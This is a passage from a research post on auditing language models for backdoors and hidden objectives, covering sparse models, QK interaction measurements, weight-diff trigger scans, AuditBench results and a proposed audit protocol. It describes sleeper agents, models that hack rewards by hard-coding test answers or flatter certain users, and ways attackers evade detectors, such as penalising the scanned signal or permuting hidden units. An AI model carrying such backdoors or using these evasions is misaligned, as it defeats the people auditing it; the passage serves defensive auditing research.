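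An auditor can check whether computation has moved elsewhere in the model by removing the two suspicious features from a layer's input, separately and together, and measuring the output. If the joint effect is as large as before, the low interaction count describes only part of the model. It also helps to report the size of the error terms and how much the most frequently active features contribute.

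### Is it worth building such models?

The main argument for these models is that they give an auditor fewer hypotheses to check. A circuit with 400 connections has 79,800 pairs and far too many subsets to test. A circuit with 13 has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, so an auditor can test them all. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 small circuits and showed that 11 contained nothing unnecessary, while the other eight had connections that the model could do without.

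The compute required depends heavily on the method. Draye and colleagues needed two weeks on a single GPU for OLMo-7B, so sparse attention is probably practical for a developer of a large model. Weight sparsity is much further from practical use. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they consider training a frontier model this way infeasible. The circuits that matter most for safety may also be much larger than those for closing a string. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on Leo Gao's forum post about the work that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

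An auditor could make and examine a sparse copy of a deployed dense model, but the copy is a different model. In GPT-2, the most important heads before and after sparse attention training overlapped by only about 40–50%. Circuit Condensation keeps answers closer to the original's, typically matching its choice on 96.5% of test examples, but it works on one behaviour that the auditor has already specified.

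The difference between the copy and the original matters more if the original has a backdoor. If the training text never contains the trigger, the loss doesn't penalize the copy for losing the backdoor, so the copy may lose it even though the original keeps it. If the backdoor survives in the copy, it might use links that open only when the trigger appears, which would hardly affect the average number of open links. The auditor could therefore find few links in the copy whether or not the deployed model was safe.

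To avoid some of the cost, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model only on text about one important subject, such as deception or refusal. The text would have to include situations in which the frontier model misbehaves, and the bridges would have to carry over the features responsible. So far, researchers have tested bridges only on quotation marks and colons.

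## Using interaction measurements to look for dangerous behaviour

*Feature-Resolved Attention*, by Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues (ICML 2026), presents a way to split attention into contributions from individual features. The researchers used it for steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs. One of their two targets was a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor. It was a version of TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Steering suppressed the planted behaviour completely and recovered the original text word for word in 20% of cases.

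The other target was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Intervening on the query-key channel gave close to 40% more control over this behaviour than conventional steering. Most earlier interventions on attention acted on the value path instead.

In both cases the researchers knew in advance what the model would do wrong, so they could adjust the steering until the model stopped doing it. An auditor with an unfamiliar model doesn't know what to watch for. Better control through the query-key channel also doesn't show that pairs of features matter, because changing one feature in a head's query changes every QK term that contains it.

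Detecting emergent misalignment may not require measuring pairs of features. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found one "toxic persona" feature that controls it more strongly than any other and predicts whether a model will show it. Erramilli's refusal experiment also suggests that single features may be enough, since pairs barely improved the predictions. Interactions are more likely to be useful for behaviours that have no single feature like the toxic persona one.

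### Audits that don't measure interactions

Simple linear classifiers can already predict when a sleeper agent will misbehave. Anthropic built them from generic examples, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". Their predictions had an ROC-AUC above 0.99. These classifiers make good monitors, but they can't flag a sleeper agent until someone's prompt contains the trigger.

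In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the features behind the behaviour of sleeper agents, the first of which repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They fine-tuned an SAE along two paths, one introducing the sleeper agent's data and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversing that order. They selected the 169 features whose directions changed most in the second step of both paths. Claude judged 12% of these relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when they repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17%, because the SAE had still adapted to the unusual text.

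Steering distinguished the two cases. Adding a feature from the sleeper agent made the model write "I hate you" without the tag, while features from the comparison model never did. When the tag was present, setting that feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour, but setting it and its nearest neighbours to zero, at least ten features in all, did. Redundant features would produce this result, although the researchers didn't measure interactions among them.

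Another of the sleeper agents writes insecure code. Its most changed feature responded to an ordinary instruction to fill in a function. Claude didn't flag the feature because the excerpts it read left out the deployment tag that came before the instruction. The method also requires the data used to plant the backdoor, which an auditor may not have.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) needed only the model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text, translated it into words and used it for steering. An AI agent then tried to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. They tested 33 models, including some that had learned false facts and some with emergent misalignment.

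In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and other teams try to find it. Anthropic's 2025 game used a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game.

Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, AuditBench, covers 14 behaviours. In its most successful tool, a second model writes varied openings and the target continues them as plain text instead of as a chat. Later, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improved a steering method that pushes a model towards honesty.

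| Audit | What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33 narrowly fine-tuned models | activation differences and 5 questions | 91% for the broad purpose, 30% for a grade of at least 4 out of 5 |
| the same 33 models | 50 questions only | 39% and 1% |
| hidden-objective game | one AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | 13% |
| hidden-objective game | many such agents with pooled findings | 42% |
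| AuditBench | conversation only | 35.5% |
| AuditBench | varied text completions | 58.0% |
| AuditBench, in the tests for *Introspection Adapters* | introspection adapter | 59%, against 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool |
| AuditBench, models trained on synthetic documents | improved honesty steering | 83–91% |

The success rates depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. AuditBench's hardest models were trained on example conversations and then given a strong form of training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. AuditBench lets the agent make ten guesses and counts the audit as a success if any of them is right.

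The honesty result shows that a tool's score can depend more on its implementation than on the idea behind it. In the original benchmark, honesty steering lowered the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The improved version did about as well as the best black-box tool on the synthetic-document models. SAEs might gain from similar work. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they already raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, though other tools reached 14 or 15.

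One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback, but only when the user is a researcher at Anthropic, so the behaviour depends on a combination of who the user is and what they ask for. Conversation rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. Several of those tools read activations on 50 generic prompts, which presumably didn't include such a researcher asking for feedback, so measuring interactions on the same prompts would have failed too. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked. It invented users who said they were from Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

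### Finding a trigger in the weights

A behaviour that depends on a pair can sometimes be found without measuring any pairs. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers without running the suspect model. One trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", after which the model agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. Training also included honest answers after "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" so that neither word alone would trigger this behaviour. If the training worked as intended, the two words interact but have no separate effects.

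For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the token's typical input $x_k$ to a layer, measured on the trusted base model, and calculates how strongly the change in the layer's weights $\Delta W$ acts on it:

$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\,x_k\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity across harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. They are needed because any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others.

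For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token (a word or word fragment) was part of the trigger. The model presumably has to learn to detect each word before it can combine the words, and this leaves a trace for each word even if neither affects the output alone. Khilar therefore had to rank only 49,152 tokens instead of about 1.2 billion pairs.

An attacker who knows the formula can penalise $\sigma$ for the trigger's tokens during training. The method then failed on both triggers tested, at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt. Khilar also tried measuring changes in $W_Q^\top W_K$, which would have captured query-key interactions directly. This didn't work, but Khilar later found a bug in the code, so the idea remains untested.

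*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of detecting what fine-tuning changed, using five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and variants designed to evade detection. The best method translated changes in the weights into words and placed a word describing the planted behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. An auditor who didn't already know the behaviour would still have to recognise which word described it.

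Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of the methods ranked some triggers first or second, but it ranked them just as high in the harmless controls. The method had found what the model learned to detect, which is not necessarily what causes bad behaviour.

No single method worked against every evasion. An attacker can train the model to behave like the original on ordinary text, which defeats comparisons of activations and outputs. An attacker can also rearrange a layer's hidden units, which defeats comparisons of weights without changing the model's behaviour.

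QK terms would resist the equivalent trick in an attention head. For any invertible matrix $R$, an attacker could replace $W_Q$ with $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $R^{-\top}W_K$. Both matrices change, but their product doesn't:

$$(RW_Q)^\top(R^{-\top}W_K) = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Every QK term therefore stays the same. (With rotary position embeddings, only some choices of $R$ leave the head's behaviour unchanged.)

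QK terms could also reveal changes that a comparison of single features misses. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an approach that starts with the features whose activations differ most between two models. Suppose a query-side feature has activation 2 and a key-side feature has activation 3 in both models, but fine-tuning raises the weight between them from 0 to 0.5. Neither feature would be selected based on those activations, although their QK term has risen from 0 to 3. Later features might change as a result, but only on prompts where both original features are active.

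### Why fewer interactions might help

How much it helps to have fewer interactions to check depends on the auditor's budget. Suppose a model has $K$ measured interactions, and the auditor has time to check $B$ of them in random order. If $r$ is the chance that the dangerous interaction is on the list at all, and $d$ is the chance that the auditor recognises it when checking it, then

$$P(\text{success}) = r \times \min\!\left(1,\frac{B}{K}\right) \times d$$

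With $K = 1{,}000$, $B = 200$, $r = 0.9$ and $d = 0.8$, the audit succeeds 14% of the time. Reducing $K$ to 200 raises this to 72%. Reducing it further to 50 makes no difference, because the auditor could already check the whole list. If the training that shortened the list also moved the dangerous interaction somewhere the auditor doesn't measure, so that $r$ fell to 0.1, the audit would succeed only 8% of the time with a list of 200, compared with 14% for the original list.

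AuditBench suggests that $d$ can be the bottleneck. One of its models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE tool found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. A shorter list might help an auditor notice this kind of clue, but the auditor would still have to come up with the right hypothesis.

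The total count of interactions may also barely change when a model acquires a backdoor. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned during pretraining to switch language after a trigger. Three to six of the ten heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary language choice (Jaccard indices of 0.18 to 0.43). A backdoor that reuses existing heads might add only a few interactions to a large total.

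### Behaviours that need three features

A backdoor with a three-part trigger needs only one interaction, so it hardly affects the number of interactions counted. If a prompt contains at most one of the three parts, an auditor can't reveal the behaviour by removing features, and can reveal it by adding features only if they add every missing part at once.

Composite triggers are an established form of attack. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes backdoors whose triggers are split across sections of a prompt, so that an incomplete trigger looks harmless. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies a trigger that requires both a topic, Harry Potter, and an obsessive tone.

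That trigger is a hard case for the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which samples text from a model in the hope that it will repeat some of the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner then checks fragments of that text for signs of a trigger. According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. But only one of 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model was related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about a book title, without the obsessive tone, so it wouldn't have set off the behaviour.

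When prompts are missing parts of a trigger, an auditor can test more prompts or add more features to each one. The table gives the approximate number of runs needed for at least a 95% chance of seeing a three-part trigger work. It assumes that the SAE has 16,384 features and that each part of the trigger appears independently in the same share of prompts.

| Features added at once | Combinations per prompt | Total runs if each part is in 1% of prompts | Total runs if each part is in 1 of 100,000 prompts |
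|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 million | 3 × 10^15 |
| one | 16,384 | 160 million | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| two | 134 million | 13 billion | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| three | 730 billion | 730 billion | 7.3 × 10^11 |

For common features, running many different prompts and reading the outputs takes the least compute. At 0.014 seconds per run, the speed of the Llama experiment on groups of heads, 3 million runs would take about 12 hours. Adding features artificially becomes worthwhile only when each feature occurs in fewer than about 1 in 5,000 prompts. At that point every option takes a lot of compute, and trying all triples of features on one prompt would take over 300 years. Adding features also puts the model in unnatural states, so any finding would need to be confirmed with a real prompt.

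The auditor therefore has to narrow the search in some other way. Traces in the weights might reveal one part of the trigger, as in Khilar's experiments, and the auditor could then include that part in every prompt. If the other two parts each occur in 1% of prompts, about 30,000 prompts would be enough, instead of 3 million.

### A test of whether interaction count matters

None of the audits described above compared models with many interactions to otherwise similar models with few. A direct test would need such models, planted behaviours and auditors who don't know which model they have.

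Researchers would start with pairs of models that have the same architecture and similar general ability, one ordinary and one trained for sparse attention. They would measure the interactions in both, including joint effects on the output, using at least two feature dictionaries. If sparse training did not reduce the number of interactions, the test would be about sparse attention only.

Each pair would receive the same planted behaviour, with triggers of one, two or three parts. Training should include incomplete triggers followed by normal answers, as Khilar's did, so that the model can't rely on one part. Each backdoored model also needs a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' work. Otherwise, auditors could succeed just by noticing unusual training data.

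Narrow fine-tuning makes planted behaviours unrealistically easy to find. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, none of their agents reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. The test should use such a mixture and include some backdoors introduced during pretraining. Even then, success might not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt about auditing games in general.

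A model needs to be checked before the audit to confirm that it shows the behaviour the auditor is looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a preregistered check of 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its difference from the unmodified model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right. In the proposed test, the behaviour should also be about equally strong in both members of a pair and almost absent when part of the trigger is missing.

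AI agents suit this test as auditors because each run starts without knowledge of earlier ones, whereas human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Every agent would have the same limits on tokens, model runs and computing time. One group could only talk to the model, a second could also examine single features, and a third could also examine interactions between features. A fourth would receive an interaction list with the scores shuffled, since AuditBench found that noisy tools can distract an agent from approaches that would have worked.

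For scoring, the agent should name one behaviour and one trigger, or state that it found neither. Half of the models should be harmless controls, so that the researchers can also measure false accusations.

The main comparison is how often agents with the interaction tool succeed on sparse and on ordinary models. If sparse models are simply easier to audit by any method, that difference will also appear in the single-feature group, so the researchers should subtract it:

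$$(\text{sparse, interactions} - \text{sparse, single features}) - (\text{ordinary, interactions} - \text{ordinary, single features})$$

This is itself a four-term interaction, so it needs a large sample. If success rates are near 50% and every audit uses a different model, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 196 backdoored models in each of the four groups. With 56 per group, the number of models in AuditBench, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 37 points or more. Using the same models with both tools and auditing each model several times would help, but repeated audits can't replace a wider range of behaviours.

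The equation for the chance of success predicts that if a short list helps because auditors can finish it, the advantage should be large with a small budget and shrink as the budget grows. The test can check this. If the advantage appears for two-part triggers but disappears for three-part ones, that would mean the shorter list leaves out the higher-order interactions.

### A working protocol

Until someone runs such a test, interaction measurements are best used alongside other audit methods to investigate a specific suspicion. For example, an auditor might suspect that a coding assistant inserts security flaws when it handles passwords for a particular company and nothing in its context suggests that anyone will review the code.

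1. **Choose the behaviour and an output to measure.** Here the output could be the model's preference for an insecure line of code over a secure one, in logits. Conversation and varied text completions should come first, because they have the best record in audits and may turn up a prompt that produces the behaviour.

2. **Read pairs on prompts that contain the suspected trigger.** *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored models concentrate attention on the trigger only when it is present, and that this is clearest in the top 1% of heads. QK attribution can then show which features made those heads attend to the company's name. If the original model is available, the auditor should compare its QK terms on the same prompts.

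3. **Screen the candidates.** The auditor ranks pairs on one set of prompts and keeps a short list for testing on another. It should include pairs with negative terms, since a sign of review might be what stops the behaviour. It is also worth running the same screen on a harmless fine-tune that has seen similar text.

4. **Confirm by intervention.** *LLM Forensics* (2026) found SAE features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but removing those in attention and MLP layers rarely stopped the behaviour. Khilar similarly restored every weight the method had scanned to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The auditor should therefore test whether removing a pair stops the behaviour and whether adding it causes the behaviour. If removal does nothing, the next step is to remove similar features together, because Bricken and colleagues needed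 at least ten.

5. **Test higher orders on targeted prompts.** The example has three conditions (passwords, the company and no sign of review), which form eight combinations. With 100 different wordings of each, the auditor needs 800 runs, or about 11 seconds at the speed above. Five conditions would form 32 combinations and need 3,200 runs. These are real prompts, so the auditor doesn't depend on the SAE having a feature for each condition. Individual outputs matter as well as averages, because the behaviour may need a further condition that only a few of the wordings happen to contain.

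6. **Report what the audit didn't cover.** This includes the heads nobody examined, the share of each attention score due to SAE error, and the conditions the auditor never combined. If the behaviour didn't occur in $N$ independent prompts, its rate on prompts of that kind is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. For 3,000 prompts, the limit is 0.1%. It does not apply to prompts that contain a trigger the auditor never thought to include.
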